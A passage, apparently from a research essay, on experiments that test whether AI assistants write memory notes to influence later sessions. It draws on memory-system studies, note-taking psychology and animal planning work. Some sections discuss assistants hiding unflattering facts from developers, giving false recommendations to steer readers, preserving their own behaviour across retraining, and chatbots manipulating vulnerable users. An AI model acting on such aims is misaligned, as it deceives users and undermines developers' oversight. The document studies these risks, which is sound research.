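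With explicit feedback, agreement between the learned rules and the characters' real preferences rose from 53.3% in the first week to 95.0% in the tenth. With implicit feedback it reached only 63.3%, and more of the substantial revisions moved away from the real preference (46.1%) than towards it (37.1%). Chen and colleagues then checked what the system stored in later conversations.

| System and feedback | Agreement of learned rules with real preferences | Wanted facts stored | Distracting facts left out |
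|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, explicit | no rules | 88.9% | 10.9% |
| AdaMem, explicit | 95.0% | 93.6% | 20.1% |
| Mem0, implicit | no rules | 86.6% | 10.2% |
| AdaMem, implicit | 63.3% | 92.3% | 18.1% |

AdaMem did better than Mem0 on both measures, but it still stored about four-fifths of the facts that its own rules should have excluded. Chen and colleagues call this the *learning-to-execution gap*. With explicit feedback, the rules' agreement with the real preferences was about 32 percentage points higher than with the other kind, but the system left out only two percentage points more of the distracting facts.

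The evidence is limited because a language model from a third family judged both the rules and the stored facts, and because all the stories were artificial. The effect on later answers was also unstable. Across the main experiments, accuracy rose from 80.0% with Mem0 to 84.35% with AdaMem, and the best of the four conditions gained 9.0 points. When Chen and colleagues repeated that condition with 20 new stories, the gain was 1.45 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to 3.25. Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the rules and the writing directly on what the system stored, so that gap doesn't depend on this gain.

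Because of this gap, unchanged notes are ambiguous in an experiment on why a system writes. The system may not have learned about the change, may have found it irrelevant, or may have revised its rule and then failed to follow it. AdaMem keeps its rules in readable text, so an experimenter can inspect the rule and the notes separately. If a system has no written rules, the experimenter would need to test it on a comparable case, such as a direct instruction to leave out a certain kind of fact. If the system kept storing those facts despite the instruction, then the fact that it also kept writing recommendations that nobody loads would be weak evidence that it had never written them for later sessions.

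## Varying whether the memory will be read

An experimenter can test whether an assistant writes notes to affect later sessions by copying a session just before the assistant would write, telling each copy something different about what will happen to the memory, and comparing what the copies store. The experimenter first needs to make sure that later sessions use the notes, because otherwise even an assistant that cares only about those sessions has no reason to write them.

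### Checking that the reader uses the note

The later task should be one that the reader cannot do without the note. Mishra and Mishra (2026) built such tasks in *When Does Memory Help?*. In one session, a simulated user settles a fact, such as the size of a refund, and tells the agent not to act on it yet. A task in a later session requires that fact, and a program checks that the agent can't find it in the later session's inputs or work it out with its tools. Agents without a memory completed none of these tasks but 83–100% of the tasks that needed no memory.

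Loading the right fact is not enough. In one set of tasks the fact changed between sessions, and a system that searched its memory retrieved the latest value in 55 cases. The agent acted on it in 30 of them. (The true number may be slightly higher, because the automatic check sometimes missed a value that the agent had reformatted.)

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested recall and use separately for 1,000 user preferences. They asked each system a direct question, such as whether the user had any seasonal allergies, and also gave it a task in which the answer should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. The best of the 16 systems acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. The researchers then gave the model more help in 722 cases where a memory system called Mem0 had recalled a preference without acting on it. Giving it the original conversation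 fixed 30.7%, and stating the preference outright fixed another 53.0%. The remaining 16.2% still failed.

An experimenter who wants a strong effect should therefore put a plainly worded recommendation directly into the reader's context. Relying on a search tool to retrieve it can make $r$ much lower than it seems. Most systems in *Keep It InMind* (2026) recalled a stored fact almost perfectly on request, but when a question called for the fact only indirectly, it reached the model's context in at most 12% of runs. Telling a writer that the next session "will load" a memory that depends on search would be misleading.

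The reader also has to respond to the note's content, not just its presence. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, studied a system that gives agents short lessons from past tasks. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or strings of meaningless symbols made almost no difference. Comparing only agents with and without the lessons would have wrongly suggested that they were using the lessons. A third group of readers should therefore load neutral text of the same length, like the filler sentences about routine record-keeping in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026). In the running example, filler should leave later success at 0.3, and only the real recommendation should raise it to 0.8.

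If the assistant's own notes serve as the test material, the comparison notes should come from a matching session. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user made a passing remark in an earlier chat, and the assistants' notes recorded it in 78–100% of cases. With these notes, Google's Gemini left important information out of later answers more often than with no earlier chat, by 14 percentage points. The rate was only 3 points higher than after the same chat without the remark, which was not a significant difference, so most of the remark's apparent effect came from having had an earlier chat at all.

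It also helps to know what the reader did with the note. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, had a language model judge the use of memories in 8,000 recorded runs of software tasks. The judge compared each memory with what the agent could already see, then looked for later actions that depended on a detail found only in the memory. Agents did not use 51–80% of the relevant entries, depending on the system. They acted on 714 entries, of which 421 helped, 16 did harm and 64 had no effect. The judge could not determine the effect of the other 213. In just over half of the 714 cases, the agent first acted on the entry some steps after receiving it, so an experimenter who looked only at the reader's next action would miss many uses.

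Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) coded a similar effect in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, where opening the record of a past run changed agents' plans in 43% of cases. The judges relied on the agents' stated reasoning, which may not be what changed the outcome. A stronger test, where possible, is to run the reader twice from the same starting point, once with the note and once with filler, because any consistent difference in its actions must come from the note.

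This check needs the same model that will later read the memory, because a note that greatly changes one model's behaviour may hardly affect another's. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents with notes from earlier, harmless sessions took unsafe actions at rates ranging from about 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 0.05 for Claude Fable 5.

### Forking the session

A fork is a copy of a session, taken just before the write, that continues under a different experimental condition. The experimenter runs the assistant up to a chosen point, saves the conversation, the files and the memory store, and starts several copies from there. Everything the assistant has seen and done is then the same in every copy. Each copy receives one new message about the memory, for example:

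- "When this session ends, the memory file stays in place and the next session loads it."
- "When this session ends, the memory file stays in place and the next session does not load it."
- "When this session ends, the system erases the memory file and the next session starts without it."

The software should then do what the message says. The experimenter records whether each copy stores the recommendation, how long the note is and how much effort the copy puts into it.

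| Why the assistant writes | Kept and loaded | Kept, never loaded | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | writes | writes | writes |
| Scratch paper for the present session | writes | writes | writes |
| Instruction to record everything | writes | writes | writes |
| Benefit to a later session | writes | does not | does not |
| Wish to leave a record, read or not | writes | writes | does not |

Keeping the file but never loading it helps separate the effect of the file being read from the effect of it lasting. If the assistant stops writing only when the system will delete the file, it may value the record itself, or it may suspect that a person will look at the file one day. If its writing drops by the same amount whether the file will be deleted or kept but not loaded, that suggests it writes because the file will be loaded. Deletion may also suggest that the project is ending, so I would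 give more weight to the comparison between files that are kept and loaded and files that are kept but not loaded.

The experimenter should choose where to fork each session by a rule that doesn't depend on whether the assistant wrote a note, such as forking at the moment when it submits its answer. If the experimenter instead searches old logs for sessions with a note and forks each one just before the note, all of the original sessions will have ended in a write, partly by chance, and some of their copies will not write even if nothing changes. The experimenter should also continue some copies with no message to see how often they write by default.

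A late fork can also miss preparation. An assistant that expects a later session to read its notes may run an extra test early on to find out what to recommend. If the fork comes just before the assistant writes its notes, every copy already includes that test, so comparing the copies would not reveal it. Forking at the start of the session would, but the copies would then differ in many other ways by the end.

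### Setting the loading probability

Between "always" and "never" the experimenter can state other values of $r$, which makes the prediction much sharper. Suppose that writing lowers present success by $d$ and that later success counts for a fraction $w$ of present success. Loading the note is worth 0.5, so writing pays only when

$$r > \frac{d}{0.5\,w}$$

With $d = 0.1$ and $w = 1$, the threshold is again 0.2. An assistant that wrote at 0.5 but not at 0.3 would be acting as if $w$ were between 0.4 and about 0.67. The point at which the assistant stops writing therefore gives an estimate of how much it cares about later success.

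Changing $d$ should move the threshold. The table shows the net gain from writing when both sessions count equally.

| Stated $r$ | Writing lowers present success by 0.1 | Writing lowers present success by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| 0.3 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| 1 | +0.40 | +0.25 |

At $r = 0.3$, a forward-looking assistant should write in the first case and not in the second, even though it reads the same sentence about its memory in both. An assistant that reacts to the word "never" would change its behaviour only at $r = 0$. One that writes less whenever it sees a low number would have no reason to move its threshold with $d$. Real assistants will probably change gradually around the threshold. How many copies are needed to detect this is a statistical question for later.

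As with retraining, the assistant has to give up something to write to memory, and it has to know roughly how much. One way to arrange this is to give it a fixed number of remaining actions, so that writing takes one it could have used to run another test of its work.

The software must also load notes at the stated rate. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reserves some retrieval slots for memories drawn at random with known probabilities, to measure which memories are useful. The same mechanism would work here, as long as the writer is told the probability before it writes.

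### Why secret deletion tests nothing about the writer

Secretly deleting the file after the assistant finishes its note cannot replace these messages. The assistant never learns of the deletion, so the forward-looking writer and the habitual writer would keep writing the same notes, as with any hidden change to $r$. Secret deletion does show what the reader loses without the note, which is the information needed for the preliminary check.

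### A separate place for scratch work

Notes that the assistant uses as scratch paper would still appear in the conditions where the memory will not be read, and they could hide a real effect on the notes meant for later. The simplest control is to fork the session after the assistant has submitted its final answer, when a note can no longer help with the present session.

That isn't possible if the experimenter wants to study notes made during a task. In that case the assistant also needs a scratch file, which the system always deletes at the end of the session. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) argues that language agents need a private working memory anyway. The scratch file should use the same commands as the memory file but take slightly less effort to write to, so that an assistant with no interest in later sessions has a reason to prefer it. If the assistant writes as much as before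 but moves its notes to the scratch file when it learns that nobody will load the memory file, then the notes serve the present task and only its earlier choice of the memory file served a later one.

The scratch file's contents must not reach later sessions, even indirectly. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a system that generates guidance for the current task and then discards it, but keeps a record of what the agent did. The guidance can still shape that record and so affect later sessions. A similar leak in this experiment would give an assistant that writes for later effects a second way to influence later sessions, and it might use the scratch file for that purpose.

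### Obedience and wording

Agents save less when asked not to. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested ways to stop agents saving users' claims in memory. A strong instruction against saving lowered the rate from 22.8% to 14.2% in one agent and from 23.6% to 13.9% in another. A weak warning lowered it from 22.8% to 20.8% in the first agent. The memory worked normally throughout, so an assistant told that its memory won't be read could easily save less because it took the message as an instruction not to save, and the drop would look like concern for later readers.

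Instructions can also have the opposite effect. The memory file in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) begins with a header that instructs the agent to put itself in the mind of its "future self". An assistant that kept careful notes under this header might only be following that instruction. The experimenter should remove any such header, or at least keep it the same in all conditions and describe the result as the behaviour of an assistant that was asked to write for the future.

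Conditions described in the same number of words can still differ in how much they discourage writing. The comparison between two projects, borrowed from the two-lever experiments with rats, also helps here. The experimenter can tell half of the copies that the next session will not load the notes for project A, and the other half that it will not load those for project B. Both groups read an equally discouraging sentence, so an assistant that takes it as a general hint to write less should do so for both projects.

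A second control pairs each loading condition with a tone that encourages the opposite behavior. One message might say that storage is expensive but the next session will load the file, and another that storage is plentiful but the next session will not load it. *A Validity-Guided Workflow for Robust Large Language Model Research in Psychology* (2025) recommends combining the change of interest with changes that should not matter. If the tone has a larger effect than the loading condition, the assistant is mostly responding to hints about whether to write.

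A coded message removes any consistent difference in wording between memories that will be read and those that won't. Each copy is told that its memory file belongs to storage class 3 or storage class 7, and a manual among the project files explains which class the next session loads. The manual names class 3 in half of the projects and class 7 in the rest, so neither number is associated with the memory being read. However, the assistant has to look up the code and apply it, and some copies will fail.

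The experimenter should write many versions of the messages. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) used 12 templates written by two people to test how far pressure in a prompt disrupts models' factual answers. Compared with the standard script, the templates lowered the measured effect by 13 percentage points on average in one model and by 29 in another. If the researchers had used only the standard script, they would have overestimated how easily all three models gave way.

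Mentioning the memory might also prompt an assistant to write. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) addresses a similar problem in agents that are prompted to keep working whenever they stop. Some agents received only a marker line, with no instruction to continue. In nine of ten comparisons, this did not differ significantly from sending nothing, which suggests that the instruction accounted for most of the prompt's effect. The equivalent for memory is a message that gives the file's location but not what will happen to it.

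Models may also read more into a change than the experimenter intended. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) discusses an experiment in which a model's simulated customers became more likely to buy as the price rose, up to a point. Telling the model what the experiment was changing restored a plausible pattern. Experimenters could similarly tell an assistant that the company chooses at random which projects will have their memory loaded. The assistant would then have less reason to look for a hidden meaning in the message, though it might begin to suspect a test.

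### Loading rules that no human text contains

An assistant that only imitates a considerate colleague would also pass the basic test. The experimenter can make this less likely by using a rule for loading the memory that no colleague has ever faced.

In a simple version, the next session loads the file only if the digits of the previous session's number add up to a multiple of three. It would load the file from session 4,215, whose digits add up to 12, but not the one from session 4,216. This rule excludes only the crudest imitation of people. No human text links digit sums to note-taking, but the assistant might work out that nobody will read its file and then do what a person would do.

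A better rule makes the best note look unlike anything a person would write. Suppose that the file already has nine lines of no value, and that the next session loads a single line chosen at random. If the assistant adds $n$ copies of its recommendation, the next session loads one of them with probability

$$r = \frac{n}{9 + n}$$

One copy gives $r = 0.1$ and two give about 0.18, both too low to justify losing 0.1 in present success. Three give 0.25, so if extra copies don't reduce present success further, the assistant should write the line at least three times or not at all. When the next session loads the whole file, one copy is enough. An assistant that imitates human notes would probably write one line in both cases.

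An assistant might also fail to repeat the line because it can't do the arithmetic. To check this, the experimenter can ask another copy of the model directly how to make the line likely to appear in the next session. If that copy doesn't think of repeating it, the fact that the assistant wrote the line only once is little evidence about its reasons. Repeating the line would be stronger evidence, although an assistant that has learned to solve puzzles in its prompts might treat the loading rule as another puzzle.

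### What students' notes are for

Psychologists have long asked whether notes help people through the act of writing them or through reading them later. Di Vesta and Gray (1972), in *Listening and Note Taking*, called the first function encoding and the second external storage. They had students listen to short passages, with or without taking notes, and tested what they could recall. An AI system's notes can serve two corresponding functions, as scratch paper and as memory for a later session.

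Kiewra and colleagues (1991), in *Note-Taking Functions and Techniques*, separated the effect of taking notes from the effect of reviewing them by comparing three groups. One took notes on a lecture and did not review them, another took notes and reviewed them, and the third missed the lecture and reviewed somebody else's notes. Students who took and reviewed notes did better than those who only took them. The benefit of taking notes alone seems to be small. Kobayashi (2005) combined 57 comparisons in *What Limits the Encoding Effect of Note-Taking?* and found an average effect of about 0.22 standard deviations.

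Like GitHub's comparison of agents with and without memory, these experiments measure the effects of notes but not the reasons for writing them. To learn why people write notes, the experimenter has to change, before they write, what they expect to happen to the notes.

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) came closer to this in *Google Effects on Memory*. Participants typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. Those who expected the erasure later remembered more of the statements. *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises the wider finding that people who expect to have access to information may remember its location better than its content. Much like the forks, the experiment changed only an expectation, but this affected how much people remembered, not what they wrote down.

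The effect also seems to depend on trust in the saving process. Schooler and Storm (2021) reported that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information only if they had found the process reliable. People who doubt that a file will survive have good reason to memorise its contents.

### Jays that store breakfast

The best-known animal experiment of this kind is reported in *Planning for the Future by Western Scrub-Jays* (2007), by Raby, Alexis and colleagues. Scrub-jays hide food and recover it later. Over six days, each bird spent three mornings in a compartment where it received breakfast and three in another where it did not. In the evenings it ate powdered pine nuts, which it could not store. One evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave the birds whole nuts and, in each compartment, a place to hide them. The birds stored more in the compartment where they had received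 no breakfast.

The birds had never before been able to store food in this setting, so they could not have learned to do so from earlier successes. Similarly, each fork writes once after it is told about its memory, and gets no reward or feedback that could teach it a new habit.

One objection was that the birds might associate one compartment with hunger and hide food wherever they had been hungry, without anticipating the next morning. A second experiment addressed this by providing breakfast in both compartments, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. When the birds could store both foods, they tended to put each one in the compartment that did not provide it, which hunger could not explain.

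However, a jay following a simpler rule, storing more of a food wherever it has found less of it in the past, would behave in the same way without planning for breakfast. Amodio and colleagues (2021) set up experiments with Eurasian jays, a related species, in which this rule and planning for the future predicted different patterns. The birds' behaviour fitted neither prediction, and was best explained by an even spread of food over the available places. The result makes it harder to treat food-storing experiments in general as evidence of planning, though it doesn't show what the scrub-jays were doing.

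An assistant might write a recommendation whenever its memory file looks short. If the files happened to be longer in the condition where the memory won't be read, it would write less there for a reason unrelated to reading. Using forks of the same session prevents this, because they start with identical files. The experimenter can also give the assistant a file whose dated entries show that earlier sessions always loaded it, along with a message that the next session will not. If the assistant is thinking about the next session, only the message should affect what it writes.

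### Experiments with language models so far

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a language model the same task in two conditions, telling it in one that later sessions will read its notes and in the other that they will not. AI companies may have run such tests without publishing them. The closest published work changes other things about the notes.

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* studies the summaries that agents write for themselves when their context window is nearly full. From one of the paper's prompts, the agent learns that it will use the summary to continue the task in a fresh context. With a shorter prompt, it has to write a note to itself so that it can continue. In both cases, the agent has reason to expect that the summary will be read. Adding a third version, in which the agent knows that the system will discard the summary, would test whether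 the agent writes for the sake of continuing.

*The Agent Board* (2026) reports a pilot in which an agent moved database tables one at a time and then left a note that another run had to resume from. In one condition, the agent knew only that it should leave a note for a reader. In another, the note had to state the facts the reader would need. After 200 tables, the other run could resume successfully from 1 of 20 notes in the first condition and from all 20 in the second. In 17 of the 19 failures, the note lacked only the number of tables already moved.

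What an agent is told about its reader can greatly affect whether its notes work. But the agent expected a reader in both conditions, and the second condition also told it what to write, so better instructions could explain the entire result. The failures also show that an experimenter should look at effort and content as well as later success, because an agent may write for its reader's sake and still leave out the one number the reader needs.

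## Varying who reads and what the reader does

An assistant that writes a recommendation only when a later session will load it is writing for some effect of the loading. It may want the reader to know a fact, the later task to succeed, or later sessions to keep working the way it does. Telling copies of a forked session whether anyone will load the note can't separate these aims, because loading serves all of them. The experimenter can separate them by keeping $r$ at 0.6 and changing the reader.

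Suppose the later job in the running example could be done with any of three software libraries, and the assistant has found out which one works. A reader succeeds with probability 0.8 using that library and 0.05 using either of the others. Without a note, the reader picks a library at random and succeeds with probability $(0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 = 0.3$, as before. With the note, it uses the recommended library.

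### Who reads the note

The experimenter can tell the assistant that the next reader will be the same model, another model, the user or a developer. An assistant that wants to preserve its own later behaviour has a reason to write a note only if the same model will read it. An assistant that wants the later task to succeed should also write for another model, if that model would use the note equally well.

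But the assistant may have good reason to think that another model wouldn't, because the other model might know less about the project, lack some of the tools or put less trust in notes. The message should therefore say that both readers have the same files and tools and follow notes equally often, so that only the reader's name differs. Anthropic used a similarly narrow contrast to test whether its models favour their own kind. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes how researchers checked whether Claude models rated transcripts more highly when told that Claude had written them. The bias was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, but larger for some other Claude models. That test measured how models judge text, so a model that passed it might still write different notes for its own later sessions.

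A retrained version of the same model is another useful reader. An assistant that wants its current priorities to last might write more for a successor that could have lost them than for an exact copy, which would already have them.

People affect the later task only if they act on what they read. If only the user will read the note, an assistant that aims at later success should write it if the user chooses the library, and not otherwise. A developer may also judge the assistant by its notes. For example, the coding assistant discussed earlier could record that one reviewer approves any short change without reading it. If it stores this remark when only later sessions will read the file, but leaves it out when a developer will read it too, it may be hiding the remark from the developer or just being tactful. To find out which, the experimenter could give the assistant an equally unflattering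 fact that doesn't help to win approval, such as that the reviewer is often rude.

### What the reader does with the note

The experimenter can also change how the reader responds. Suppose the later session has instructions to try an independent approach, so it avoids whatever library the notes recommend. After loading the note it succeeds with probability 0.05, which makes later success

$$0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.15$$

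if the assistant writes and 0.3 if it doesn't. Including the 0.1 that writing takes from present success, the note now has a net effect of −0.25. An assistant that aims at later success should drop it. So should one that wants later sessions to behave as it does, because the note would drive them away from its own choice. An assistant that only wants the reader to know which library works should still write, since the reader learns this even if it acts against it.

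This reader also makes a false recommendation useful. If the assistant recommends a library that doesn't work, the reader avoids it and picks one of the other two, which gives a success probability of $(0.8 + 0.05)/2 = 0.425$. If the note is certain to be loaded, that is 0.125 better than leaving no note, slightly more than the 0.1 that writing takes away. An assistant that cared only about later success would therefore recommend a library that doesn't work. If the tested assistant did this, it would be strong evidence that it was writing to influence what the reader does rather than what the reader knows. If it didn't, that would show much less, because it might be unwilling to write something false.

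### What the reader already knows

If the reader will find the same fact in the project manual, an assistant that writes only to inform has no reason to record it. Neither does an assistant that writes for the sake of later success, provided the reader will act on the manual. Putting the fact in the manual therefore distinguishes both assistants from one that writes out of habit, but not from each other.

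To separate them, the experimenter can describe a reader that will know the fact but often fail to use it. Feng and colleagues tested recall and use separately and found that such readers are realistic. Suppose a reader with the manual uses the right library half the time and a wrong one otherwise, but always uses the right one if a note reminds it. The reminder raises its success from 0.425 to 0.8. At $r = 0.6$ the expected benefit is 0.225, so the note is still worth writing to improve the reader's success, even though the reader already knows the fact.

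An assistant told that the reader has a manual may take this as a hint to keep its notes short. To check for this, the experimenter can give the assistant two facts to pass on and vary which one the manual covers, as in the comparison between two projects.

### What the later task is worth

Cancelling the later task is equivalent to making a rat's food unattractive. However, if the later session doesn't run, nothing will read the note either. The experimenter should therefore tell the assistant that the session will run and load the note, but that nobody will use the session's result. An assistant that aims at later success then has no reason to write, while one that wants to inform the reader or preserve its own behaviour still does.

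The experimenter can also reverse the goal. Suppose the later session has to find a library that breaks the program, but will still use whichever library the note recommends. An assistant that aims at later success should now recommend one of the libraries that don't work. Reversing the goal has an advantage over cancelling the task, because the assistant should write a different note instead of no note, and a general reluctance to write couldn't explain that change.

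### Predictions for four writers

The table assumes that each writer has only one aim and believes what the experimenter tells it. "Writes" means the writer names the library that worked in the current session.

| Reader and later task | Aims to inform | Aims at later success | Aims to preserve its own later behaviour | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, follows the note | writes | writes | writes | writes |
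| Another model, follows the note | writes | writes | does not | writes |
| Same model, avoids what notes recommend | writes | does not | does not | writes |
| Same model, will learn the fact anyway and act on it | does not | does not | does not | writes |
| Same model, will know the fact but needs a reminder to act on it | does not | writes | writes | writes |
| Same model, but nobody will use the result | writes | does not | writes | writes |
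| Same model, with the opposite goal | writes | names a different library | writes | writes |

For each aim, one condition affects only a writer with that aim. Only a writer that aims to preserve its own behaviour stops writing the note when another model will read it. Only a writer that aims to inform stops when the reader just needs a reminder. Only a writer that aims to succeed responds to how much the result is worth.

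A real assistant may have several of these aims at once. The experimenter then has to remove those reasons together, as with the two deaths in the bomb example.

### Animals that adjust to an audience

Biologists have run similar tests on animals, and call it an audience effect when a signal depends on who is there to receive it. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) varied what the receiver knew. Three male bonobos each watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A partner sat opposite and would help the bonobo get the food. In some trials the partner watched the hiding through a window, and in others an opaque barrier blocked the partner's view. The partner then waited ten seconds before choosing a cup.

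Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. The odds of a bonobo pointing were 0.29 times as high when the partner had seen the food being hidden as when the partner had not (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67). The bonobos also pointed sooner for the ignorant partner. In a control experiment, one bonobo pointed more for an ignorant partner than when nobody sat opposite, which suggests that he was not just reaching for the food. The sample is very small. Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) that the effect was present in "at least two of three bonobos".

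Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, argues that rewards could have taught the bonobos when to point. During familiarisation, a partner who had seen the food being hidden always revealed it, so the bonobos could learn that they did not need to point in those trials. When the partner had not seen it being hidden, a bonobo that did not point got the food only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye found no evidence of learning during the experiment, but the bonobos may have learned the rule before the tests began. Tauzin also cites experiments with larger samples in which apes and human infants had to change how they pointed without practice. Both could do so, but only the infants did it to give an ignorant partner more useful information.

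The same objection applies to a language model. If developers rewarded it for leaving out what readers already knew, it may have learned a rule about which facts to omit, and following that rule would look like a wish to inform. The experimenter should therefore include a kind of reader unlikely to have appeared in training, as with the unusual loading rules.

Experiments on alarm calls separate the effect of what the listener knows from the effect of who the listener is. *An Audience Effect in Sooty Mangabey Alarm Calling* summarises experiments in which researchers showed model snakes to lone animals. Chimpanzees were more likely to call when newcomers did not know about the snake, and also when the newcomers were socially important to them. Sooty mangabeys, a species of monkey, showed neither effect, though most of those tested were young. The chimpanzees may also call because they are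 afraid. *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality* examined this explanation in 27 snake trials by comparing calls in the 30 seconds before and after newcomers arrived and checking how close the caller was to the snake. Forking a session deals with the equivalent problem in an assistant.

Experiments on scrub-jays give reason for caution about explaining a whole pattern of results by a single aim. *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'* (Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012) describes an experiment in which seven jays hid worms either alone or in view of another jay, and came back for them hours later, always alone. They moved a larger share of the worms to new places if another jay had watched them hide the food. In another experiment, nine jays moved more after a dominant bird had watched than after a subordinate bird had watched or after they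 had hidden the worms in private. The jays seemed to be protecting their food from a thief that knew where it was.

However, van der Vaart and colleagues reproduced all these differences with a simulated bird that did not remember whether anyone had watched. In the simulation, an onlooker causes stress, and a stressed bird moves its worms around more while hiding them. Later it confuses its old hiding places with the new ones, finds empty holes, becomes stressed again and moves more worms. The simulation shows only that this explanation is possible. *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* tested the explanation by removing food the jays had hidden, and rejected it.

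Changing what the onlooker wants is closer to changing the reader's response. Ostojić, Legg and colleagues (2017), in *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies*, found that how scrub-jays and Eurasian jays protect their food depends on what the onlooker currently wants. Stress at being watched would explain this result less easily than it explains a difference between watched and unwatched birds.

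### Models that treat users differently

No published experiment appears to have tested these reader changes on a language model's memory notes. The closest evidence concerns replies to users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could get positive feedback from them. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Gameable users rated it highly for encouraging the harmful behavior, while the others preferred sound advice.

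The chatbot learned to encourage the gameable users and to give the others appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were gameable. It could identify the gameable users from background information about their character. When Williams and colleagues gave it two almost identical users with different character traits, it treated them differently. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish the model trained with 2% gameable users from the original model.

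Comparing the matched users shows that the replies depend on the kind of person who will read them. This difference arose because training rewarded high ratings. To test whether the trained model still aims at ratings, an experimenter could tell it that a gameable user will not rate the conversation, or that this user now gives low ratings for encouragement. If it still encouraged the user, high ratings would probably not be its present aim.

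The model's own explanations do not settle this. When Williams and colleagues had it reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as serving the user's well-being, though it was often willing to manipulate the user for that supposed benefit. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its reply.

Later work found that the effect depends heavily on the situation. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using equal numbers of gameable and other users. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated the gameable users, and how this difference varied with model size.

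| Setting | Correlation between model size and the difference in treatment |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot, user with an ongoing problem | −0.84 |
| General chatbot, user considering a harmful act for the first time | +0.81 |
| General chatbot, political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy setting and more harmful in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the first-time advice setting step by step. Making the chatbot a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between model size and harm. The results came close to those of the therapy setting only when the prompt also described the user as vulnerable and the gameable users no longer wrote in a recognisable style. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are better at noticing and exploiting subtle cues, such as signs that a user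 wants approval.

Two models of about 7 billion parameters without safety training were about as exploitative in the therapy setting as the smallest chatbots, so size alone did not protect users. The models' behaviour before the new training did not reliably predict which of them would exploit users afterwards.

Experiments on notes should therefore describe the reader in more than one way. An assistant might behave well when told outright that a reader trusts every note, but take advantage of that trust when the reader's earlier messages only imply it. A test that uses only the explicit description could miss this.

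### When adapting to the reader is good service

In all these tests, a difference between notes for two readers is not by itself evidence of a suspicious aim, because a good writer should adapt to the reader. An expert needs less background than a beginner, and a model without internet access needs the text of a web page instead of a link. Whether a difference suggests such an aim depends on which parts of the notes differ and whether the task explains it.

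Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, show one way to subtract ordinary adaptation. They asked 15 models to advise customers choosing between two options, such as a refund and a travel voucher. They first recorded which option each model recommended by itself, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. Each customer's message had two versions that differed by one sentence, which said, for example, either that money was "extremely tight" or that it was not an issue.

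Language-model judges then marked whether each reply used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option. Let $e$ be the share of replies that did so. The targeting effect is

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

The effect is positive if the hidden goal makes the model exploit the vulnerable customer's situation more than the other customer's. Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the option they were told to, and 12 exploited distress or money worries to do so. Across the nine open-source models, the effect was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money worries. It was −3.4 points for customers who knew little about the subject, so the models exploited their situation less than that of well-informed customers.

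The sign of the effect matters because a model can treat poorer customers differently in their favour. GPT-5.4-mini did so, with an effect of −6.7 points for money worries. In one case, it advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it had been told to sell.

The same subtraction would work for notes. Suppose one reader trusts every note and another checks each claim. Some copies of the assistant are told that their score depends on how often readers follow their recommendations. The experimenter counts the notes that exaggerate how well the library works.

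| Assistant's score | Reader trusts notes | Reader checks claims |
|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on being followed | 8% | 5% |
| Depends on being followed | 30% | 10% |

The effect is $(30 - 8) - (10 - 5) = 17$ percentage points. Even without the score, the notes differ by 3 points between the two readers, and the subtraction removes this difference. Serving the reader well doesn't explain the remaining 17 points, because an exaggeration helps neither reader with the task.

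However, this method detects only the effect of a goal that the experimenter has added. If the assistant already wanted readers to follow its recommendations, that aim would be present in both rows, and the subtraction would remove some or all of its effect. To look for such an aim, the experimenter should write down in advance what the task requires for each reader. The experimenter can also have people write the most useful note for each reader and see which differences appear only in the assistant's notes.

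Reading individual notes is a poor substitute for these comparisons. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise replies that exploited a customer's situation, and the best one was right 83% of the time. But classifiers trained on openly promotional replies could barely tell whether a push came from a hidden instruction once the model had been told to conceal it. They scored between 53% and 61%, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation 100%. A reader might likewise see a push in a note without being able to tell whose aim it served.

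### Reported notes to later instances

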